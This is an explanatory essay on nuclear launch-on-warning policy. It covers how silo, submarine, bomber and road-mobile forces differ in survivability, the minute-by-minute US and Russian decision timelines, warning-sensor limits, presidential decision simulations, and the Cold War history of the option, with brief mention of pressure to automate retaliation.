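# Launch on Warning, Launch Under Attack and the Pressure to Automate Nuclear Retaliation

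## Submarines, bombers and land-based missiles

Launch on warning is a plan to fire nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The United States and Russia have kept missiles ready to fire at short notice for decades, and the US Department of Defense believes that China is now acquiring the means to launch on warning. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which carries its warheads through space, takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. To fire before impact, a government has to detect the attack, judge the report, decide and pass on the order within that time. The short deadline also explains the interest in automation, because machines could shorten some of these steps or, at the extreme, retaliate without waiting for a leader.

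Leaders have reason to accept such a deadline only because some of their weapons could not survive an attack and be used to retaliate afterwards. Whether a weapon could survive depends mainly on where a state keeps it.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before that side can use them. It is a form of counterforce, which targets the opponent's weapons and command posts rather than cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders or cuts the communication links they need to order retaliation, and it can succeed even if the weapons survive.

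Since the early 1960s the United States has spread its long-range nuclear weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known together as the triad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on strategic nuclear forces attributes this arrangement in large part to rivalry among the military services, each of which wanted a share of the arsenal. The argument that the three types complement one another came later, but it has merit because they differ in whether an enemy can find them, whether they can move, whether leaders can call them back and how reliably orders reach them.

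### Silos and use-or-lose pressure

A silo is a hardened concrete shaft that holds one missile. The United States keeps all its ICBMs in silos scattered across five states in the Great Plains and Rocky Mountains. Nobody can hide a silo from commercial satellites, let alone from the better ones an opposing military has. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) use commercial satellite images to track Russia's silos. Images from February 2026 showed them that construction had begun at five silos of a single regiment.

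A silo cannot move either, so its protection lies in its strength, and strength helps only if attacking warheads land far enough away. In the 1970s a group of American hawks argued that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough, to within about 1,000 feet, to destroy US silos. The fear was premature. According to von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, a Soviet official's archive later showed that Soviet ICBMs had still not reached the necessary accuracy by 1991. American missiles had, with the ten-warhead MX in 1986 and the submarine-launched Trident II in 1990, and it was Soviet and Chinese silos that became vulnerable. (How many silos would survive a real attack is a matter of calculation, and a disputed one.)

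Missiles in silos create use-or-lose pressure, an incentive to fire early because waiting may mean losing the weapons. If a report of several hundred approaching warheads is true, a president who waits may lose much of the silo force within half an hour, but nobody can undo a launch ordered on a false report. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the Sentinel, the planned successor to the Minuteman III missile, states that no one can recall a US ICBM or destroy it in flight after launch. The Air Force fits test missiles with explosive charges that split the rocket open if it veers off course, but von Hippel explains that it leaves them off armed missiles because an enemy might obtain the destruct code.

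Multiple warheads make the pressure worse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), part of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual survey, notes that one attacking missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. Putting several warheads on a silo missile also makes its silo a more valuable target. After a policy review in 2010, the United States cut each Minuteman from three warheads to one, so that an attacker would on average have to use more than one warhead to destroy one. Russia still has about 40 heavy SS-18 silo missiles, which can carry ten warheads each. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that each now carries about five, a reduction Russia made to stay within New START, the treaty that capped each country's deployed warheads at 1,550 until it expired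 in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia has said it will respect the limits as long as the United States does. But if either country loads warheads back onto its silo missiles, it will have more to lose in each silo.

Defenders of silos see the silos' exposure as an advantage. Peters (2026), in *America's Strategic Deterrent*, an assessment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, argues that an enemy would have to commit a nearly prohibitive number of warheads to attack hundreds of hardened silos. If there were no silos, the enemy could destroy bombers at their bases and submarines in port with relatively few weapons. That is a good reason to have silos, but it does not make the missiles inside any safer from an attacker willing to use that many warheads. Peters himself relies on the possibility of prompt launch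 to keep such an attacker unsure.

Silos have one clear strength in communication. Any of five underground control centers can launch a given Minuteman by buried cable or radio, and a crew in an airborne command post can also launch it.

### Submarines

A missile submarine on patrol has no fixed location for an attacker to target. Peters calls the American boats "virtually undetectable" at sea, and although future sensors may change that, there is no public evidence that an attacker could find a whole fleet today. A president who receives a report of incoming warheads can therefore wait to see whether they explode and still have the submarines the next day. Submarine-launched missiles, like those from silos, cannot be recalled, but their basing does not force anyone to fire them on an uncertain report.

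Submarines have this protection only at sea. Of the 14 US missile submarines, eight to ten are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The others are at two home ports or in overhaul. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, gives an average of 90 warheads per submarine, nearly a quarter as many as the entire Minuteman force carries. Losing even one submarine in port would therefore be a large loss, though a single one surviving at sea could still carry out a large retaliation.

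Submarines are harder to communicate with than land-based forces. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged crew listens for short messages on very low frequencies and normally does not reply, to avoid giving away its position. An attack on the transmitters could therefore delay a launch order even if the submarine and its missiles are undamaged. States keep aircraft and other relays as backups for this reason.

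Submarines can also shorten the time an opponent has to decide whether to launch. Von Hippel notes that a submarine-launched missile may need only half the flight time of an ICBM, and less if the submarine is close to the coast. Kristensen and Korda therefore treat submarines as stabilizing when they give their owner a secure second strike and as potentially destabilizing when they patrol near an opponent. An early example appears in declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research organization. Soviet missile submarines allowed the Soviet Union to wait before retaliating, but they also threatened the US ICBM fields. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, considered this threat and suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer.

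### Bombers and road-mobile missiles

Bombers are the only strategic weapons that leaders can launch and then recall. They take hours to reach their targets and can turn back until the crew releases a weapon. An air force can therefore launch its bombers on a doubtful warning to save them from destruction on the runway, then bring them home if the warning proves false. In a study of missile and bomber defense around 1960, the planning board of the US National Security Council counted recall as an important advantage of bombers. The board considered it "questionable" that US doctrine would ever permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on information from a warning system alone.

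This works only if the aircraft can take off in time. During the Cold War the United States kept armed bombers on strip alert, with crews waiting near the runway, but it no longer does. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons; the bombs and cruise missiles are stored at or away from the bases. Russia follows the same practice. Half an hour's warning would do little for a bomber without weapons or a ready crew, so the advantage depends on deciding hours or days earlier in a crisis to arm the aircraft and put them back on alert.

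Bombers on the ground are the most vulnerable part of the triad, and an attacker can hit them without using nuclear weapons. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent drones against five Russian air bases. Satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers, four at Olenegorsk and three at Belaya, out of a strategic fleet of fewer than 70. Russia has since moved most of its remaining Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the far east of the country.

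A road-mobile ICBM, carried and fired by a large truck, falls between the silo and the submarine in vulnerability. Russia and China put many of their missiles on trucks after more accurate American missiles made their silos vulnerable. The United States planned something similar for the MX, shuttling 200 missiles among some 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon instead put 50 MX missiles into existing silos and adopted an "interim" policy of launching before incoming warheads hit, which is still in place.

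A missile truck dispersed along forest roads is hard to find, and an attacker's information about its location soon goes out of date. In its garrison, the truck is nearly as exposed as a silo and much less sturdy, so its survival depends on leaving early enough and on the enemy then losing track of it. Russia has stationed a laser system called Peresvet with at least five mobile missile divisions to cover their movements, possibly by blinding reconnaissance satellites. But intelligence services watch for nuclear forces leaving their bases as a sign that an attack is coming, so dispersal that relieves use-or-lose pressure on one side may alarm the other.

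| Basing | Can an attacker find it? | Can it move? | Can leaders recall it? | Can orders reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missile | Yes, at a known address | No | No | Yes, by cable and radio, while the command posts last |
| Road-mobile missile | Easily in garrison, with difficulty when dispersed | Yes | No | Yes, mainly by radio once dispersed |
| Submarine | In port, but hardly at sea | Yes | No, once it has fired | More slowly, by low-frequency radio |
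| Bomber | Easily on the ground | Yes | Yes, until it releases its weapons | Yes, on the ground and in flight |

### Forces and alert levels in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 9,745 warheads for potential use in January 2026. Of these, 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of those on high alert belonged to the United States and Russia.

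The following figures come from Kristensen and Korda and from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, including its *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The Russian and Chinese totals for silos and trucks are sums across missile types.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 launchers, many still empty |
| Road-mobile ICBMs | None | 198 | 132 launchers |
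| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable strategic bombers | 65 | About 60 | 20 |
| Deployed strategic warheads | About 1,670: 400 on land, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases | About 1,796: 892 on land, 704 on submarines, 200 at bomber bases | Perhaps 34 |

The American numbers are the most reliable because the US government publishes more than any other. Russia has released no treaty data since September 2022, and outside estimates of its forces will become less certain now that New START has lapsed.

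The United States and Russia both keep silo-based ICBMs and part of their submarine force ready to fire within minutes, and both leave their bombers unarmed in peacetime. Since the defense act for 2017, the US Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 ICBMs deployed on alert.

China has 475 ICBM launchers, more than the United States or Russia, but only about 620 warheads, most of which it stores away from the missiles. An estimated 34 warheads are on missiles, but the figure rests partly on private remarks by US officials, and Kristensen and Korda consider it quite uncertain. The US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though no public evidence shows nuclear warheads on them. The department believes that China is preparing an "early warning counterstrike," in which satellites and radars would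 let it fire before enemy missiles arrive.

Britain relies on submarines alone. It has about 120 deployed warheads and keeps at least one boat on patrol at all times, but doing so has been a strain, and patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s have reportedly stretched to between 150 and 200. France relies mainly on submarines but also has about 50 nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft. Neither country has land-based missiles. The United States also relies heavily on submarines, which carry close to three-fifths of its deployed strategic warheads, while Russia has about half of its own on land-based missiles.

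### Four moments to fire

Before a nuclear attack, intelligence might suggest that one is coming, which is called strategic warning. After the enemy launched its missiles, sensors would detect them, which is called tactical warning. The first warhead would land some time later, and the last would land minutes or hours after that. A state can fire its own weapons at four points in this sequence.

Preemption comes earliest, after strategic warning and before the enemy has launched anything, when the evidence consists of inferences about what the enemy intends. The first integrated US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included preemptive options. After a briefing that put American deaths from the Soviet response far higher than he had heard before, President Kennedy said that preemption was "not possible for us." The National Security Archive nevertheless finds that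 a preemptive option has remained in US plans.

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the first detonation. At that point, leaders' only evidence of the attack is sensor data. The option requires good sensors, and Soviet officials at first ruled it out because theirs were too poor.

Launch from under attack is the Soviet and Russian idea of firing after detonations on home soil have confirmed an attack, while more warheads are still on the way. The missiles and command links must keep working amid the explosions. The option became more plausible for Moscow in the early 1980s, after it had hardened some of its ICBMs, including the SS-18, against nuclear effects.

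The last option is ride-out, in which the state absorbs the whole attack and retaliates with whatever weapons survive. Soviet planners valued it because it gave leaders time to decide how to respond. Of all the options, it depends most on the weapons' ability to survive an attack.

American and Russian writers use "under attack" for different moments in a nuclear attack, and translation can hide the difference. During the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch under attack and launch on warning identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Officially, then, an American launch under attack takes place before anything has exploded, while a Russian launch from under attack takes place after. Not all Americans kept to the official definition, however. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading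 critic of launch on warning, some senior commanders had pre-delegated authority, or advance permission to launch under stated conditions. They had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for massive destruction, and Strategic Air Command called that delayed response launch under attack. This is closer to the Russian meaning. Readers therefore need to check whether a text means a launch before or after the first detonation.

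Waiting longer before launching gives more certainty that an attack is real, but more weapons may be destroyed in the meantime, and how many depends on how they are based. When an Air Force general cited launch on warning to justify a new system of warning satellites, a witness recalled, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, replied angrily that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure that enough survived. He turned the satellites down in August 1962, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. He was willing to pay for survivability so that the United States could wait. After the mobile MX scheme failed, his successors instead accepted a short deadline for launching rather than pay for an expensive new form of basing. Von Hippel regards low cost as the policy's main advantage.

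The more a state relies on weapons that an attack could destroy, the more pressure it faces to decide early. The United States has enough warheads at sea to wait, and the Biden administration's 2022 policy review stated that the country "does not rely on" launch under attack, but it retains the option and keeps missiles on alert. Submarines do not remove the pressure entirely, because a leader who fears decapitation may worry more about being unable to give the order than about losing the missiles. Britain faces less pressure because it has no silo-based missiles that it would need to launch before they were hit. For decades, China stored its warheads separately from its missiles and could not have launched within half an hour. It has now built 320 new silos at publicly known locations, along with the early-warning satellites that would let it launch from them before an attack arrived.

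## From detected launch to launch order

Specialists call the sensors, people, links and procedures that turn a warning into a launch order nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the American sequence for a Russian attack with ICBMs alone. Blair practiced launch on warning as a young officer in Montana and later interviewed many of the generals who ran the system. His timeline is still a critic's reconstruction, and the government has published nothing as detailed to check it against.

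### Detection and the first rating

A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes after launch, and their exhaust is hot enough for infrared satellites to detect. US satellites pick it up within about a minute of launch and send the data to several command centers at once. These include the Pentagon's war room, Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The United States began deploying such satellites in the early 1970s, and Blair thinks launch on warning was not feasible before then.

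A 111-page Strategic Command instruction from 2011 describes what happens to the data. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained it through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026) summarizes it in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM STRATEGIC INSTRUCTION 534-16* and cautions that a newer version may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch from auroras, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's direction and location to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centers by computer link or by voice.

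Strategic Command can adjust how readily the system reports a launch, but a setting that catches more real launches also produces more false reports. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated." The military balances this tradeoff differently for different users. Troops within range of short-range missiles get the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports, because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. Warnings that might lead to a nuclear decision are supposed to be unambiguous.

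Four minutes after the launch, according to Blair, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as none, medium or high. A medium rating is enough to bring in the president. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same threshold. At this point some of the missiles' engines may still be burning, and the rating depends on infrared data alone.

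### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two types of sensor, based on different physics, must both detect an attack before a warning is believed. In practice, satellites detect the launch, and ground radars must then detect the missiles in flight. The main US warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England, and another radar helps determine the size and targets of an attack.

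The rule works because the two sensors should not make the same mistake at the same time. Solar glare can fool an infrared sensor, for example, but it does not return a radar echo. If each system had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a false attack during a given half hour, and the errors were independent, the chance of both occurring together would be one in 100 million. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas made this argument in a 1970s study, later published by the National Security Archive, and called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal." But the errors may not be independent, because data from both kinds of sensor pass through some of the same command centers, where a fault or an intruder could corrupt both reports. Later analysts were less sure, and both the United States and Russia have received false warnings of attack.

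The two sensors also have to cover the right area. Under the 2011 instruction, an infrared or radar system gets the top rating, green, if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come, so a system rated green could still leave a quarter of that area uncovered.

Timing is a more serious limitation. In Blair's sequence, the radars detect the missiles between 10 and 15 minutes after launch, but the president's briefing on how to respond is over by minute 10. The president therefore starts to weigh a nuclear response with evidence from only one type of sensor. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to decide.

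Even when satellites and radars both detect a missile, officers cannot be sure what it carries or why it was fired. Infrared satellites detect a burning rocket and radars track objects in flight, but neither can show what is inside a warhead. Officers can infer from the type of missile that it is probably nuclear, though the inference is weak if that type can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Saltini and colleagues call this overlap between nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement" and warn that it can lead a state to misread an opponent's action. Sensors also cannot show whether the missile was fired on a leader's orders, by accident or without authority. Nobody is likely to launch several hundred missiles by mistake, so the size of an attack offers a clue, but not proof.

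Even the target may be uncertain. Radars predict where a warhead will land by projecting its path, but Russia, China and North Korea are developing missiles and warheads that can change direction in flight. According to Blair, launches with confusing flight paths led officers to notify Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama of ambiguous threats in real time on several occasions, which never happened during the Cold War.

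Sensors that detect nuclear explosions could establish whether the warheads were nuclear, but only after the first ones had exploded. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department concluded that a president might be unable to know for certain that the attack was real, or that striking back was right, until someone had confirmed nuclear detonations. Satellites introduced soon afterwards gave presidents better information, but they could not provide that confirmation before impact.

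### The president's seven minutes

Between minutes four and nine, staff find the president and connect the available advisers by telephone or video. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about ten others, including the vice president and the secretary of defense, are supposed to join. Some have failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views, and the president does not need their approval.

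The briefing lasts about a minute. The duty officer in the Pentagon's war room, who may be a one-star general or a colonel, describes the threat, lists the prepared responses with their likely civilian casualties and recommends one. A military aide who travels with the president shows cards summarizing the options. The president then has until about minute 17 to decide, which is seven minutes in Blair's timeline. Elsewhere Blair says roughly six, the figure President Reagan also gave.

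Once the president has chosen a plan, the war room asks for proof of identity, and the president reads from a set of "Gold Codes." These codes show only that the caller is the president, and the military always holds the separate codes that make a launch order valid. The war room puts those validating codes into a message about half the length of a tweet, along with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It sends the message directly to missile, submarine and bomber crews and, at the same time, to the other nuclear command posts. Strategic Command then retransmits the order as a backup. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

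Missile crews receive the order at about minute 20. They compare its codes with those they already hold, set their missiles to the chosen plan, unlock them and send the launch signal. The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, in a staggered sequence set in advance. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

American submarines do not fire until minutes 35 to 40, because they first have to rise to launch depth and prepare their missiles' guidance systems. By then the Russian warheads are already landing. The rush in the previous half hour is meant to launch the 400 silo missiles before they are hit, and it also gives the president a chance to issue an order before an attack can destroy the means of sending one.

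### Two time budgets

By Blair's figures, the steps other than the president's deliberation take a total of 20 minutes in an ICBM attack. That leaves the president seven to ten minutes to decide, depending on when the first warhead lands.

A missile from a submarine off the American coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The second budget below generously assumes that the flight takes 15 minutes and that staff reach the president and advisers in one minute instead of five.

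| Step | Who or what does it | ICBM, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and rate the warning | Computers process the data, people give the rating | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reach the president and advisers | People | 5 | 1 |
| Brief the president | People | 1 | 1 |
| Announce the choice and prove identity | President and war room | 1 | 1 |
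| Write and send the order | War room, over electronic links | 2 | 2 |
| Check the order and unlock the missiles | Launch crews | 2 | 2 |
| Launch the silo missiles in turn | Computers, on a preset schedule | 5 | 5 |
| **All steps except judgment** | | **20** | **16** |
| **Left for judgment** | | **7 to 10** | **None, and one minute short** |

If the president cared only about getting the first few missiles out, the five-minute launch schedule would no longer count against the time available, leaving four minutes for judgment. With a ten-minute flight, even that would be impossible. Cruise missiles fired from close to the coast could be even worse, because they might not be detected until they exploded.

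A submarine attack shortens the deadline more for Washington than for the missile silos, because Washington is near the Atlantic and the silos are far inland. The first missiles could kill the people who give the launch order well before others reached the silos. A president in Washington may therefore have to decide before the first warhead arrives there, even if most of the Minuteman force is still safe at that moment.

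Computers already do much of the work at both ends of this sequence. They turn satellite signals into reports, discard duplicate messages, predict where warheads will land and time the launches. People rate the warning, brief the president, choose the response and turn the launch keys. But some of these human steps involve little judgment. Blair and his crewmate rehearsed so often that they could fire scores of missiles "reflexively" within one or two minutes of an order, and he thought launch on warning turned people at every level into "virtual automatons." Automating the keys would so save at most a minute or two. Assessing the warning and reaching the president take longer, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in assessment and decision support.

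### How long the steps really take

Several estimates from the 1970s and 1980s disagree by more than the entire time allotted for the president's decision. In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, reported that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timeline, the first missiles leave their silos five minutes after the decision and the last leave five minutes after that. The time for the first launches fits the RAND figure once the climb is included.

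The McDonnell Douglas study was much less optimistic. It found that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, which it called the most surprising delay in the process. Six minutes had once been enough, but the Air Force had lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. Decoding and transmitting messages took another four minutes.

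Blair, who served on a launch crew at about that time, told the National Security Archive that the analysts were wrong. He said that crews needed three minutes at most and that the 11-minute standard may have dated from the late 1960s. His experience is good evidence of what a trained crew could do, although a rule meant to synchronize many crews could still have made a fast crew wait. If it takes ten minutes to detect a 30-minute attack and brief the president, the McDonnell Douglas figures leave five minutes for the decision, or 13 if crews need three minutes instead of 11.

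Later planners seem to have settled on the shorter times. Falcone and colleagues write that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, leaving 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. That sounds like more time than Blair describes because the 25 minutes cover so many steps.

All these calculations assume that the command system is still working. In mid-1981, officials in Reagan's Defense Department examined what would happen if Soviet submarines attacked that system first. In one scenario, with US forces already on full alert, command and communications systems came under attack 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea. That is less than the four minutes Blair's sequence allows for the first confidence rating alone. The officials found that "no combination of systems and procedure" could assess the warning, obtain a decision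 and send out the order in 3.5 minutes.

The 1981 finding concerns a hard case, and the Reagan administration spent heavily on command systems partly in response to it. Faster radios and sturdier command posts can help a government retaliate after an attack, but they do not lengthen a missile's flight or give a president more time to think before it lands.

### The Russian sequence

The Soviet Union designed its procedure on the assumption that its leaders would not have enough time. It had no radars far beyond its borders like those the United States has in Greenland and England, and its warning satellites could confirm an attack but added little time for a decision. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a sequence that divides the decision into two parts.

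The Russian procedure begins with an alarm, which the warning system classifies by size, from a single target to a massive launch. Once officers at the General Staff have validated the alarm, the duty officer sets up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably has to include the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use portable terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear suitcases," to send a preliminary command.

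In peacetime the Russian system is physically unable to carry a launch order. The preliminary command connects the circuits so that it can, but does not itself launch anything. Leaders can send it on an uncertain warning because they can still decide not to fire. In the Soviet procedure, the General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders could issue a launch order. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to act if the leadership was lost. The Perimeter system was part of this arrangement.

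An American president has no equivalent intermediate step to protect against decapitation. The president can also order a launch alone, whereas Podvig thinks a Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not.

It is unclear how closely Russia's current procedure follows the Soviet one. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if the country receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. That wording permits launch on warning. Podvig suspects that it is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedure is unchanged, since the geography is the same. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as warning systems improved. Most of the public evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, and it is not enough to settle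 the question.

### Putting people in the president's place

No president has had to make this decision in earnest, so researchers have tried to simulate it. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), built a virtual-reality scenario called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card that holds the president's codes. The participant plays a newly sworn-in president who learns that missiles are heading for the United States and has to respond before they destroy the country's ICBMs.

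IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* puts the deadline at 15 minutes and the expected deaths from the retaliatory options at between 5 million and 45 million. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to an interview with Weiner, puts the time for the decision at seven minutes, about what Blair's timeline allows. The simulation offers participants three strike options. They can also decline to respond, but the simulation does not present that as a fourth option.

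Weiner and Kütt (2025) collected the data for *Nuclear Biscuit* between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped design the project. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations," in which they recorded what people did and interviewed them afterwards. They deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public data archive.

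Most participants launched. Kütt told a Guardian reporter in December 2021 that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond" (ISPR reposted the article as *’15 minutes to save the world’*). Riles reports that two-thirds launched, many of them despite warnings that the information was uncertain. The remaining third is hard to reconcile with "very few," but Kütt was speaking while the study was still under way, which may explain the difference. Neither Riles's notes nor the Princeton project page gives the number of participants, so the two-thirds figure is best treated as a rough indication.

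In a seminar abstract for the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a short deadline and an uncertain warning are enough to make people hold back. It is much weaker evidence of how often a real president would launch, because the participants knew that nobody would die and had neither a president's experience nor advisers they had worked with for years. Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, helped to fund and design the simulation. That does not invalidate the results, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

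Real presidents may not be much better prepared. A retired general told Blair that he had stood beside President Carter during an exercise in which Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. The Soviets would almost certainly have responded by firing the rest of their arsenal at the United States. This account is one man's recollection of one exercise.

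The list of options may also have influenced the participants' choices. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a later survey experiment in which Weiner tested this. Some respondents saw only nuclear strikes, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, and those who switched came from the group that would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Some of the people who launched in virtual reality may likewise have been looking for the least bad option on the list.

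Other surveys have also found that people's answers depend on how choices are presented. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which comparing one strike with another increased support for using nuclear weapons. A strike that kills 100,000 civilians can look moderate beside one that kills two million. Respondents considered a hypothetical war with no incoming missiles and no deadline, so the result is relevant to how an adviser's list of options might steer a president, but hardly at all to the effect of time pressure. Weiner recommends requiring any briefing to present the option not to launch as prominently, on screen and aloud, as the strikes.

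## The case for launching before impact

Supporters of launch on warning argue that the option makes a president less likely ever to face a seven-minute launch decision, though few claim that a president would make that decision well. If missiles might leave their silos before an enemy's warheads arrive, the enemy risks using hundreds of warheads on empty silos while the missiles it wanted to destroy fly toward its own territory. An enemy that expects this has no reason to attack the silos, so the option can deter an attack even if nobody ever uses it.

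### An attack on empty silos

The argument does not require the defender to promise to launch before impact, or even to intend to, as long as the attacker cannot rule it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos and expects to destroy 90 percent of the missiles. If the defender is sure to wait, about 40 missiles will survive. If there is an even chance that the defender will launch before impact, the attacker faces either 40 missiles or all 400, and has used 800 warheads either way. A government that attacks to limit retaliation cannot count on facing only 40.

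Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, saw two possible benefits of launching before impact in a 1970 document that the National Security Archive later published. He expected Soviet leaders to notice that the Minuteman force could get "off the ground in time" and thought this could deter them from striking first. If deterrence failed, he thought a president with good enough warning could fire 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities, instead of retaliating later with whatever survived the attack. The Archive's editors doubt that such a salvo would have limited the war.

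Submarines reduce the benefit of launching before impact. An attacker who destroyed every silo missile would still face retaliation from the submarines at sea, and that threat would be enough to deter most governments. In the early 1970s, officials on a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, worried about the number of weapons, but also about how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they thought a significant part of their force was vulnerable. Launch on warning might reassure such leaders, but it deters only an enemy who is considering an attack. It does not prevent false alarms, which are more dangerous when missiles are ready to launch within minutes.

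### How the option entered the US war plan

The United States took twenty years to put the idea of launching before impact into a war plan. On June 3, 1959, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and a member of the president's science advisory committee, briefed President Eisenhower on warning and defense. Wiesner had little faith in shooting missiles down but was more hopeful about infrared sensors, which might detect Soviet missiles early enough for American ones to "be fired before they are destroyed."

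The Air Force already had a similar system for bombers. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes the "Positive Control" system, which Eisenhower approved in 1958. It let bombers take off early and circle in the Arctic until they received orders to attack or go home, but missiles could not be held in the air this way.

Robert McNamara angrily refused, as a matter of policy, ever to launch on warning, but he thought the forces were capable of it. In November 1961 he assured Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes' warning would be enough to assess an attack, confer with the president, send the order and launch every alert bomber, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the Atlas Ds. Burr doubts that this was realistic, because crews could not launch an Atlas quickly unless they had already fueled it. The solid-fueled Minuteman removed that obstacle. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile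 crisis, the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that once the first 20 Minutemen were on normal alert, crews could launch them all in 30 seconds. By 1967 McNamara's aide Alain Enthoven was counting "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that gave the Soviet Union "a great deal to worry about."

Strategic Air Command planners favored firing on warning in 1968 because of the threat of a "pin-down" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads in the air above the missile fields to stop the Minutemen from taking off. Hardened silos would not help, since a missile is exposed as soon as it leaves one. Deterrence requires only that an enemy believe in the option of firing on warning, but defeating a pin-down attack would require actually firing. Even so, the planners judged a policy of firing on warning "politically unacceptable," which the National Security Archive suggests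 was probably because it would have weakened the president's control. The planners expected the objections to fade as warning systems and command procedures improved.

In 1969, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defense suggested launch on warning to Congress as another way to protect the ICBMs. The Nixon White House prepared to call this "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors of the time produced so many false reports. Soviet officials spoke as if both sides had already adopted the policy. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on America, told a member of Kissinger's staff that neither country would wait and that each would "simply empty out its silos."

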